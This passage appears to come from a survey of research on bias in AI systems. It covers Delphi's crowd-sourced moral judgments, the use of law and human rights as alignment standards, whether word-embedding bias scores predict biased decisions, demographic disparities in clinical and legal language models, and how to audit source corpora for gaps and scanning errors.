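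### Crowd judgments as training data

Researchers can pay people for their judgments instead of inferring them from similarity. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi to predict whether people would approve of an action described in a sentence. Their dataset, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million examples.

About 87 percent of the examples in the Norm Bank, the dataset used to train Delphi, come from one earlier dataset, Social Chemistry. Paid online workers wrote the rules of thumb in Social Chemistry, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am", about situations taken from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Jiang and colleagues separated the actions from the judgments, rephrased the actions as statements and questions, and used software to reverse some judgments so that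 Delphi would also learn to reject false rules. This turned 292,000 rules into about 1.45 million examples, so the Norm Bank contains far more examples than judgments made by people.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi agreed with the crowd's moral judgments on 92.8 percent of examples it had not seen in training, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4. They describe the crowd as mainly educated, white and American. A high score means only that a model agrees with those people, so a model that had learned their prejudices would score higher than one that had not.

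Delphi also made errors that hardly any of those workers would have endorsed. It labeled genocide wrong but "okay" if it created jobs, apparently because the pleasant phrase outweighed the terrible one, much as friendly adjectives did in the Moral Choice Machine. After the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi on a public website in October 2021, visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers from it. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the site added a disclaimer within days.

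To test Delphi systematically for bias, Jiang and colleagues combined each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, producing about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output disagreed with 1.3 percent of them overall. The rate was 6.1 percent for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2 percent.

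The change in wording matters because someone who denies that poor people "have" a right may be complaining that governments ignore it. The team counted every disagreement as bias, so it may have overstated the problem, but some disagreement remained when the wording was changed to "should", including about homeless people and people from North Korea. The test also covers only open denials of a right, so it would miss a model that affirms equal rights for everyone but judges the same behaviour more harshly in one group.

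### Does a prediction become a norm?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to training a model on crowd judgments at all. Delphi's developers present it as descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people think, not whether they are right. But users can enter a situation that nobody in the crowd considered and get the answer "It's wrong". Talat and colleagues argue that this answer is a new moral judgment, whatever the developers intended, and that it reinforces the opinions in the data.

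Talat and colleagues begin their criticism of averaging with a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight. Averaging worked because the ox's weight did not depend on the guesses, and errors in opposite directions cancelled out. But if most people in a population share a prejudice, their errors all point the same way and do not cancel out. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe. They also point out that Americans once widely accepted justifications of slavery. Such views changed because people publicly disagreed with them, and an average gives dissenters no way to persuade anyone.

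They add that nobody is accountable for the result. A crowd worker can defend a judgment about a blender, but can't control how a model later uses it.

In reply, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. Treating the majority view as binding requires a further argument, which they say they do not offer, and they oppose using Delphi for moral advice. They also reject the charge that a model built from contradictory judgments cannot yield a consistent ethics. Moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. In this process, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, philosophers adjust principles to fit considered judgments, but also reject popular judgments that conflict with principles of justice.

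The reply about consistency succeeds, though Delphi does only the part of Rawls's procedure that collects judgments. The comparison with a survey is weaker. A survey might report that 60 percent of respondents in one country disapprove of something, which shows who answered and how many disagreed. Delphi's answer "It's wrong" gives neither piece of information. Jiang and colleagues suggest future work on a system that reports a spread of opinions, which would make the comparison fairer.

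They also used Delphi to steer a story-writing program and to help detect hate speech. In these uses, software acts on Delphi's judgments, and nobody reads them as survey results. The objection by Talat and colleagues then fully applies, even if the people who made the judgments only meant to give their opinions.

A more practical defence is that researchers' own values have less influence when a system learns from many people's judgments than when the researchers write its principles. This is true of individual answers, but the researchers still choose whose judgments to use and which situations those people judge. Here they chose a dataset that relied heavily on Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general population, as Talat and colleagues note.

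### Labelling facts and labelling violations

The question that annotators answer also affects the result. Suppose a developer wants software that enforces an apartment building's rule against aggressive dogs. Annotators could look at pictures and mark whether each dog looks aggressive, or whether it breaks the rule. The first question is factual and seems more objective, and many organisations already have records of such features.

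In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Aparna Balagopalan, David Madras and colleagues tested whether labels that describe features are interchangeable with labels that judge whether a rule was broken. According to the University of Toronto, one group of participants labelled dogs for features such as being large, badly groomed or aggressive, while another judged whether each dog broke a rule about which dogs were fit to live in an apartment. People were more likely to report a feature linked to breaking the rule than to say that a dog broke it. When the team trained models on each set of labels, those trained on features predicted too many violations.

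In a hypothetical example, annotators might mark 40 out of 100 dogs as aggressive, while people applying a rule against aggressive dogs would exclude only 25, because they make allowances for a dog that is barking at a stranger or playing. A model trained to treat "aggressive" as a violation would learn to exclude about 40.

A lack of context did not fully explain the gap. The people labelling features had not known what the labels were for, but large differences remained when the researchers told them about the setting. The gap also persisted for the pictures that people disagreed about most, which are the cases where an automated decision is most likely to be contested.

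The dog experiment is a reason not to treat factual records as normative judgments. A nurse may note that a patient is "agitated" without seeing any reason to restrict the patient's care. A model trained to treat agitation as grounds for restriction would be harsher than the nurse. If staff also write "agitated" more readily about Black patients, the extra harshness would affect those patients more. The experiment did not test this racial disparity, but it would follow from the gap between factual and normative labels combined with the differences in clinical language.

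Asking people to judge whether a rule has been broken has its own risk, because they may excuse one group more readily than another and the label will not show it. In the hiring example from Suresh and Guttag, human ratings were the source of the bias. Collecting both factual labels and judgments for at least a sample is safer, since a group with the same recorded features but more recorded violations deserves a closer look. According to the University of Toronto, the researchers recommend simply that anyone who releases a dataset state whether its labels record facts or judgments.

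### Who writes the rules

Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that follow ethical guidelines to machines that make moral judgments, just as a seat belt protects people without understanding ethics. Written rules are closer to this ideal, and people can read and criticise them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares a model to a judge, since training data constrain a model roughly as past cases constrain a judge. When past cases support more than one answer, judges use principles to choose between them, and developers try to give models principles for the same purpose. In theory, then, a rule can correct a pattern that a model learned from unjust texts.

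Companies write most of these rules themselves. Claude's original constitution, from 2023, drew partly on legal texts such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Kolt and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 revision no longer incorporates them. The original also gave little guidance on which principle should prevail when two conflicted, a problem the revision tries to fix. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a "chain of command" and requires models to comply with applicable law, including any laws that still contain inequality.

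A few projects have asked members of the public to help choose principles, but Kolt and colleagues consider the usual process opaque and lacking in public scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American companies, and the crowdworkers behind Delphi were largely American too. Using an international source may not remove this bias. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) note that critics have accused even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of favouring Western liberal values.

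A language model can change the values in a text when it summarises it. In a 2021 experiment, researchers asked an early version of GPT-3, trained on text that was more than 93 percent English, to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and an appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel for humanitarian treatment as a call for immigration control. Its summaries of documents from the United Nations and its cultural agency UNESCO preserved the original values better.

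Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording negotiated by many countries resists this kind of distortion. A less encouraging explanation is that such documents may already lean towards Western liberal values, which would leave a model trained mostly on English text with less to change. The study was a close reading of a small number of examples from a model that no longer exists, so it cannot show which explanation is right or how current models behave. It still suggests that developers should check whether a model interprets a rule as its writers intended.

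### The case for using law

Kolt and colleagues propose relying less on company documents and more on law, an approach they call legal alignment. A system would follow the legal rules that would bind a person doing the same work. A diagnostic tool, for example, would meet medical standards of care and obey anti-discrimination law. The proposal also covers legal relationships, such as an agent's duty to act in a client's interest, and judges' methods of interpretation.

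The main argument is that law has public legitimacy. People who disagree about whether an act is right can often agree on a procedure for deciding whether it is lawful. In a democracy, citizens elect legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. Courts publish reasons that others can challenge, and legislatures can amend a law that works badly. Nobody outside a company has comparable powers over the constitution it writes for its AI.

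This is a good argument against leaving the rules entirely to companies. How well it supports a particular law depends on who could take part in making that law. Kolt and colleagues limit their claim to democratic societies under the rule of law, but many American legal texts date from before women or Black Americans could vote throughout the country. *Dred Scott* came from an established court that followed the correct procedure and published its reasons at length, yet this did not make the decision legitimate to the people whose citizenship it denied.

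Aligning an AI system with current law has an advantage over training it indiscriminately on old legal opinions, because the system would have to follow later corrections, such as the United States' abolition of slavery and its civil rights laws. But the system needs to know which law is in force, and courts still apply some rules that come from slave cases.

### Unjust laws and the appeal to human rights

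The hardest objection is that a law can be valid and unjust. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to carry out laws that discriminate by race or support slavery. Some legal philosophers hold that a sufficiently unjust rule is not law at all, and others that it is law but people may have a duty to disobey it. On either view, an AI system needs a moral standard to recognise such rules, because it cannot identify them by checking whether the legislature followed its procedures.

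Refusal also carries risks, because a system that picks which laws to obey could apply them unequally, and millions of people might be subject to its choices. Yet a system that never resists a law would remove a safeguard, since unjust regimes have always depended on officials and citizens who comply. Kolt and colleagues call law a "lower bound", which a safe system needs in addition to other standards. This is sensible for ordinary law, but laws that upheld slavery did not meet even a minimum moral standard.

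Kolt and colleagues give an example of a law that is not openly immoral, a tax that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. No court has struck the tax down, and its wording may not mention the minority. An AI tax adviser would be overruling a legislature on a contested question if it refused to apply the tax, but it would help the harm continue if it did apply it.

One reply Jiang and colleagues offer is to align AI systems with the universal human rights in international law, even where domestic law violates them. This works well for slavery because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits it outright, so developers don't have to rely on private moral opinion, and it doesn't matter how many people once approved of slavery. Jiang and colleagues accept that this standard intentionally excludes the views of people who support slavery.

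Human rights law gives limited guidance on how much unequal harm is too much, because someone still has to interpret a general right to equality. Kolt and colleagues criticise company principles such as "uphold fairness" for being vague, and the broad wording of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is open to the same criticism. Treaties and court decisions make human rights more specific, but governments and courts disagree about many of the details.

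The reply also weakens the original argument from democracy. Governments, not voters, agreed on the Declaration, and in 1948 much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. A critic could say that developers are now choosing an international text over the laws people voted for. The best answer is that minorities sometimes need protection from voters. This is a strong justification for human rights, but it relies on what those rights protect, whereas the original argument relied mainly on who made the rules.

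Checking a rule against human rights law also cannot reveal an injustice that the rule's wording conceals. The "insane delusion" rule from *Townshend* mentions neither race nor slavery, so a system comparing the rule's text with the Universal Declaration would probably find no conflict. To detect the problem, the system would need the facts of the case, in which the court was deciding whether a man who wanted to free the people he enslaved was sane.

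## Whether biased embeddings lead to biased decisions

An association test's result matters to a patient or defendant only if software built on the embedding treats some groups worse than others. Researchers call bias in the embedding "intrinsic" and bias in an application's results "extrinsic".

A biased embedding could plausibly contribute to a biased decision, but an auditor who relies on WEAT scores must also assume that an embedding with a higher score leads to more unequal treatment, and that lowering the score makes treatment more equal. If these assumptions are wrong, a company cannot use the scores to choose between embeddings or to show that a repair worked.

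### Altering the embedding and testing the application

By 2020 about a third of research papers on bias in language software concerned word embeddings. Yet Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no study that had confirmed that biased embeddings lead to biased decisions, so they tested this on hundreds of models. They trained embeddings with word2vec and a similar method, fastText, measured their bias with WEAT, and built applications on them. Then they made the embeddings more or less biased and again measured the bias in both the embeddings and the applications.

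They altered the embeddings in two ways. One method deleted up to 5 percent of the training text, either stereotyped sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or sentences that went against the stereotype. The other moved words in the finished embedding, for example pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" or pulling the two together.

One application identified whom a pronoun refers to. Given "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may link "she" to the nurse because it associates farmers with men. The other detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. The team measured gaps between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

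WEAT did not correlate consistently with these gaps across the experiments. In the pronoun tests, there was a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings and none for fastText. For English hate speech, the correlation with the recall gap was moderately positive when the team adjusted embeddings after training and moderately negative when they deleted sentences. The Spanish tests showed no overall positive correlation for bias against either women or migrants.

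Even the unaltered embeddings gave conflicting results. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

One likely reason is that an application also learns from its own labelled examples, which can teach it to ignore an association in the embedding or to acquire a different one. The pronoun task came closest to a consistent result because it depends on the link between gender and occupation that WEAT measures, whereas a system can detect an abusive tweet without using that link. A further complication is that FastText builds each word's embedding partly from fragments shared with other words, so changing one word affects others unpredictably.

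*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) shows that mismatched tests explain part of the result. It reran the comparison with word lists taken from the application tests. The correlations for pronouns became moderate to high, but those for hate speech stayed close to zero. An embedding with a WEAT score of zero still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall), which an audit based on WEAT alone would have missed.

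The correlation between intrinsic measures and application bias can also depend on the dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with several measures of application bias when researchers computed them all on the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure was computed on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025).

The evidence for language models is mixed. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), some studies found almost no correlation after fine-tuning, while others found stronger links when models followed prompts or wrote summaries. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) suggests that incompatible measures may have hidden a real connection. It applied the same measure to a pretrained model and to that model when prompted, and found that biases could carry over. Using the same measure avoids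 the incompatibility, but it also makes agreement more likely than when a word test is compared with a real decision.

### Judges' writing and judges' votes

The best evidence that an embedding score can track real decisions comes from human judges. Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024), in *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, trained separate embeddings on the opinions of 139 judges of the US federal courts of appeals. A judge's "gender slant" is the cosine between two directions in that judge's embedding, one from words for women to words for men and the other from family words to career words. It is high when the judge's writing associates men with careers and women with family. Slant averaged 0.19 and was above zero for almost every judge.

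These courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so researchers can compare judges who received similar cases. In cases about reproductive rights, sex discrimination and sexual harassment, judges voted against expanding women's rights about 61 percent of the time. A judge whose slant was one standard deviation (0.13) higher was 4.1 percentage points more likely to vote that way, which is about a third of the difference between judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents.

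Slant also predicted how judges treated women colleagues. Senior judges with one standard deviation more slant were 1.7 percentage points less likely to assign the majority opinion to a woman. Judges with that much more slant were also 1 percentage point more likely to vote to reverse a lower-court decision by a woman, relative to one by a man.

The reversal result is hard to interpret because the judges voted to reverse women less often than men overall (15.7 percent against 18.0 percent), and higher slant narrowed this gap. High-slant judges may have reversed women too often, or low-slant judges may have reversed men too often. Ash and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which without an independent measure of the decisions' quality.

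Random assignment supports the conclusion that drawing a high-slant judge changes the likely outcome of a case. It does not show that the slant itself causes the votes, because slant is not randomly assigned to judges. The team controlled for each judge's sex, party, religion, law school and decade of birth. They also remeasured slant without opinions from gender-related cases, and the effect on votes barely changed, at 4.6 points. Some other trait could still explain both the writing and the votes. High-slant judges also voted more conservatively in divisive cases unrelated to gender, though the effect was about two thirds as large.

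The measure also needs a lot of text. Each of the 139 judges had written at least 1.5 million words of opinions, and the results did not consistently hold when the team included judges who had written less.

These findings do not contradict the experiments with pronouns and tweets. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend WEAT for studying bias in human writing, and Ash's team used its own measure for that purpose. The team found that judges whose opinions had slanted wording also tended to decide cases differently, but it did not test whether a model trained on those opinions would decide as the judges did.

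### Predictions from hospital notes

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained SciBERT further on intensive care notes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and used the resulting embeddings in classifiers for 57 tasks, such as predicting death in hospital or identifying pneumonia. The classifiers also received each patient's age and several scores for severity of illness.

After the extra training, the model linked seven of eight medical topics significantly more with one sex, up from two. High blood pressure, for example, is about equally common in men and women, but the notes mentioned it more often for men, and the retrained model was more likely to predict a man.

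The team then compared recall, which here is the share of patients with a condition whom the classifier identified. The table counts the tasks with a statistically significant gap:

| Group | Tasks with a significant recall gap, out of 57 | Tasks in which this group did better |
|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | 13 | 8 |
| English speakers, compared with others | 7 | 2 |
| White patients | 4 | 3 |
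| Black patients | 5 | 1 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 |
| Asian patients | 8 | 5 |
| Patients with Medicare | 33 | 28 |
| Patients with Medicaid | 20 | 4 |

Most gaps favoured men, white patients and people with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. But in five of the seven tasks with a language gap, the gap favoured patients who spoke languages other than English.

Some of these gaps are probably due to chance. In 57 comparisons of two groups at the usual threshold, about three would look significant even if no real difference existed. For ethnicity and insurance, Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared each group with whichever other group differed from it most, which makes false positives more likely. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that gaps in small groups are often noise. Still, many of the ethnicity and insurance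 gaps remained significant after Zhang, Lu and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

The embeddings may not be the only cause of the gaps. Women may have more complicated combinations of illnesses, which would make any single illness harder to identify. The diagnoses used as correct answers came from hospital billing codes, which may also be biased. The team also trained a version of the embeddings designed to hide the patient's sex. With this version, the number of tasks with a recall gap between men and women fell from 13 to 9, but 20 tasks still had a gap in how reliably the classifier cleared healthy patients. A new classifier could still recover information that the training was supposed to hide, so this experiment cannot show what would happen if the embeddings contained no information about sex.

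### Race in notes that never mention it

A model can treat patients differently by race even without words such as "Black" or "white" in the text. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed such words from the nursing notes of nearly 58,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Columbia University's hospital in New York, then trained models to predict each patient's race from the edited notes. For a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one white patient, the best model rated the Black patient as more likely to be Black 83 percent of the time in Boston and 78 percent in New York.

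Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Others suggested differences in care. The words "pale", "reddened" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, although nurses should look for these signs in everyone. Nurses also mentioned a husband in the notes of 64 percent of married white women but only 50 percent of married Black women. When the team deleted the 25 most revealing words for each race from the Boston notes, the model's figure fell only from 83 to 73 percent.

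A group of 42 physicians each read ten of the redacted notes and guessed race correctly 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. The model did no better on those ten notes, because the team had deliberately chosen four that it got right, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about. The 54 percent figure therefore doesn't show that the model has an advantage over physicians. The physicians described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses, so a doctor reviewing such a model would probably not notice that it was relying on race.

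Adam and colleagues then tested whether the hidden information could affect treatment. They took real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients and randomly assigned half of the patients an imaginary condition that needed treatment. They also invented the treatment decisions, treating Black patients with the condition less often than white patients with it. A model trained on the redacted notes and these decisions learned to recommend treatment less often for Black patients. The gap in its recommendations was about 3 percentage points when the invented gap was 10 points, and almost 10 points when the invented gap was 30.

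This is strong evidence of causation because the team controlled both who was ill and who received treatment. Need was the same in both groups, so the model could reproduce the gap only by using clues to race in the notes. But the size of the effect depends on the simulation, so it is a poor guide to the effect in any real hospital. The simulation also used simple word counts rather than embeddings. It shows that the bias can come from past decisions, while the text only helps the model identify the people those decisions disadvantaged. An association test that compares the words "Black" and "white" would have nothing to measure in such notes.

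Text can also mislead a model without revealing which group a person belongs to. In Swiss court data, Wehnert and colleagues found that the word "victim" was associated with dismissed cases, and that a model trained on the data had learned this association. The French and German words, *victime* and *Opfer*, pushed its predictions towards dismissal even in cases that the court had approved. The team concluded that this was an accident of language rather than social bias, since "victim" is a neutral word in a judgment. Victims could still receive worse predictions because of it. The version of the model given the full text was right 81 percent of the time, which is no better than predicting dismissal in every case.

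### Changing only the person's group

The most direct way to test a language model for bias is to give it the same case twice and change only the description of the person. If the answers differ consistently, the description caused the difference. The auditor does not need to know the correct answer, which is useful because past decisions may be wrong. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, which ran this kind of test on 205 emergency cases, notes that its hospital data contains nurses' on-the-spot decisions and may include errors.

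*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the largest such test in medicine, in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns.

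Not every difference was a denial of care. A homeless patient might benefit from being seen sooner, but an unnecessary invasive procedure is harmful, and so is treating someone's sexual orientation as a psychiatric symptom. The test shows that the models used the labels, but not whether they learned this from medical records, web pages or human ratings of the models' answers.

The amount of bias can differ greatly between models. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made male and female versions of the records of 617 older people from a London local authority and compared how models summarised them. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, did not differ by gender on any measure. Those by Google's Gemma, released the same year, focused more on men's physical and mental health and more often understated women's needs. A care worker who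 read only Gemma's summary might therefore underestimate how much help a woman needed.

Other results also vary by model and task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care by Chinese large language models* tested Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan and found effects of sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, but fewer effects of education. Qwen, for example, rated women as needing less pain medication. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* swapped the patient's gender in 50 heart-related notes and reported a statistically significant difference in GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy.

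*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review, found gender bias in 15 of 16 studies. That count doesn't measure how large the effects were, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study that finds no bias.

The best test of whether associations predict decisions in recent language models comes from outside medicine. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, used Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the country's elite. Eight models first divided 100 points among possible answers to questions about which university or school a person with a given surname had attended. They then scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name, always with the same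 evidence.

| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Effect of an elite surname on scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

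Gemini associated elite surnames with status most strongly but gave them no advantage. Only Llama 4 Maverick gave elite surnames a statistically detectable advantage, but it was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the model's association between those surnames and status was one of the weakest. For five of the models, the data were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. The results for the two GPT models were too uncertain to rule out such an effect.

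Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20 and far from statistically significant. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the test measured associations from the models' answers rather than from their embeddings. The planned repeat runs were not done because spending had exceeded a preset limit.

The scoring task may also have limited the effect of surnames by supplying clear evidence and usually stating how to weigh it. However, elite surnames still had no reliable advantage in a smaller test without stated weights. The emergency cases produced much larger effects, possibly because they stated the patient's group outright and asked for medical judgments. No experiment has compared the two designs directly.

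Abdullah X also found that Qwen gave lower scores to candidates with any surname than to the same candidates without one. A comparison of elite and common surnames would not have shown this effect.

### What an embedding test can stand in for

An embedding test is a reasonable way to study the writing of a court or a hospital, and an easy way to decide which groups and topics to examine first. It comes closest to measuring a decision in retrieval software, which uses embedding similarity to choose documents, but even there the auditor should check which documents the software returns. Where another model reads the text and makes a recommendation, an embedding bias score, whether low or high, is not evidence of how that model treats different groups.

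Ferrara points out that testing decisions can miss bias, because equal average results can hide unequal reasoning. A model might give too much weight to one group's education and too little to its experience, so that the errors cancel out on average but still harm individuals. Ferrara proposes checking whether a second model can predict people's group from the explanations of the first model's decisions. If it can, the first model is applying different standards to the groups.

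A system can apply the same standard to everyone and still be unjust because it has the wrong objective. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) recounts that the software predicted each patient's future cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

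The software did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. An audit that compared predicted with actual costs might also have found little wrong, because the software predicted costs well. The researchers saw the problem only when they compared patients' scores with how ill they were.

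## Auditing the source documents

Tests of a model's decisions can reveal unequal treatment but seldom show which documents caused it. A source audit examines the documents themselves. The auditor lists what the corpus contains, works out what is missing, checks the text for scanning errors, searches for discriminatory content, has experts review what the search finds, and records the result.

### Listing what the corpus holds

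An inventory should give the date, place, institution and author of each document. Details copied from a catalogue need checking, because catalogues contain mistakes. Card (2025), in *Meaning Variation and Data Quality*, examined the Corpus of Founding Era American English, which legal scholars use to study what the words of the US Constitution originally meant. Some dates were wrong or vague, especially in a collection from the legal database HeinOnline, where a single document can combine texts from several years. Other documents contained modern text, such as editors' notes. An error of a few years can put a text on the wrong side of 1787, when delegates drafted the Constitution, though it hardly matters when comparing the 18th century with the 21st.

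A handful of politicians, the "Founding Fathers", wrote a vastly disproportionate share of the corpus, which contains no newspapers. A scholar who searches it for the most common use of a word may therefore be measuring the habits of a small elite.

Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024), in *SoUnD Framework*, organise this work around who is in the data, what content is in it, and how the two are associated. In a hospital's records, an auditor might count the notes about Black patients, the notes that mention violence, and the notes that do both. Checking every combination would take too long, so they advise starting with broad questions. They also distinguish facts that appear in the text from facts inferred by another model, which may have its own biases. The birth notes study by Hulchafo and colleagues, for example, relied partly on ethnicity estimated from patients' names and addresses.

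### Finding what is missing

Some gaps come from an institution's own rules. German courts remove all identifying information from published judgments, so an association test based on surnames would not work on them. In *Pile of Law*, which combines 35 sources, Henderson and colleagues compared two US bodies that rule on disability claims. About 26 percent of decisions from the Department of Labor's appeals board named a physician, but only 0.36 percent of those from the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. An auditor could use the first collection to study whether particular doctors' opinions disadvantage some claimants, but could hardly do so with the second.

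Other documents never reach the corpus because nobody has digitised them. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (Beyene and Dancy, 2026) describes Howard University's collection of Black newspapers, which has more than 2,000 titles on 2,847 reels of microfilm. In late 2025 the university was still digitising them and aimed to put 60 percent of the collection online. Black newspapers covered events that white newspapers ignored. A developer who collects only what is online may therefore get a court's account of a segregation case without the criticism that Black journalists published at the time.

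To find gaps, an auditor needs an independent list of what a collection should contain. This is feasible for statutes, because legislatures publish them session by session. Modeling Racial Caste System's *From Books to Images to Laws to Sentences* describes a project on Virginia's laws, which found that the digital library HathiTrust lacked some volumes and had poor scans of others. The team scanned these volumes itself to complete its set from 1865 to 1968. No such list exists for testimony that courts didn't record or symptoms that nurses didn't ask about.

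### Scanning errors

Old documents usually enter a corpus through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of a page into text. In *On the Books*, a project to find racist laws in North Carolina, the software read 83.76 percent of words correctly, according to UNC Libraries' *Project Outcomes*. If the errors were spread evenly, it would read every word of a five-word phrase correctly only 41 percent of the time. But the errors were concentrated in tables and numbers, so it probably read ordinary sentences more accurately than that.

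The software also had to divide each volume into separate laws, and the team initially found 27,327 mistakes in the divisions. Such a mistake can cut a segregation clause in half or attach it to an unrelated law. The team corrected 89.7 percent of the mistakes in the first version of the collection and the rest in the second.

A quick way to check quality is to count how many of a document's words appear in a dictionary. Card used a 1913 dictionary with added names and abbreviations. In the HeinOnline collection, common errors included "thall" for "shall" and "juflice" for "justice", partly because printers of the period used a long *s* that looks like an *f*. Anyone who searches for "justice" will miss those passages. A dictionary check also misses any error that produces a real word.

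Scanning quality can also differ between groups. The Library of Congress's online newspaper archive includes 344 African American titles, which had an average OCR error rate of 18 percent in earlier measurements. The library began reprocessing older scans in 2025. Beyene and Dancy reviewed 80 papers on OCR and found that Black newspapers rarely appeared in the data that developers use to train or test the software, so poor performance on them can easily go unnoticed. A single error rate doesn't distinguish scattered misspellings from columns read in the wrong order, which can join half of one article to half of another.

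Newer AI models that read images can make plausible errors, which are harder for a reader to spot than an obvious one like "juflice". In a test of GPT-4o on Russian manuscripts from the 18th and 19th centuries, 59 percent of the errors involved characters that looked historical but belonged to the wrong period.

### Why rare content is hard to find

Henderson and colleagues warn that lists of offensive words catch too much when used to search legal text for discriminatory content, because modern judges mostly use slurs when they quote the evidence in discrimination cases. Trained toxicity filters have a similar problem. The share of sentences they rated toxic in the Supreme Court's civil rights cases rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when the court was striking down segregation laws.

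The filters also disagree. For a sentence from *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969), a fair housing case, three filters gave scores of 0.05 or less and the fourth gave 0.81. Scores depend on the amount of text too. When Henderson and colleagues took 5,000 sentences that one filter had rated toxic and added the two sentences before and after each, the scores fell by about 56 percentage points. An auditor could therefore get quite different results by scoring whole opinions instead of single sentences.

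Documentation doesn't solve this problem. *Pile of Law* has unusually thorough notes on each source's rules about privacy and offensive language, but its creators wrote that they could not quantify implicit bias or offensive stereotyping in the text. Professional rules in the United States forbid judges to use slurs, but have much less effect on assumptions about who is believable or dangerous, which a judge can express in polite language.

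Even a very accurate detector produces many false hits when the content is rare. Suppose that 0.5 percent of 1,000,000 documents are discriminatory, and that a detector finds 99 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | 4,950 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Not discriminatory | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,900 | 985,100 | 1,000,000 |

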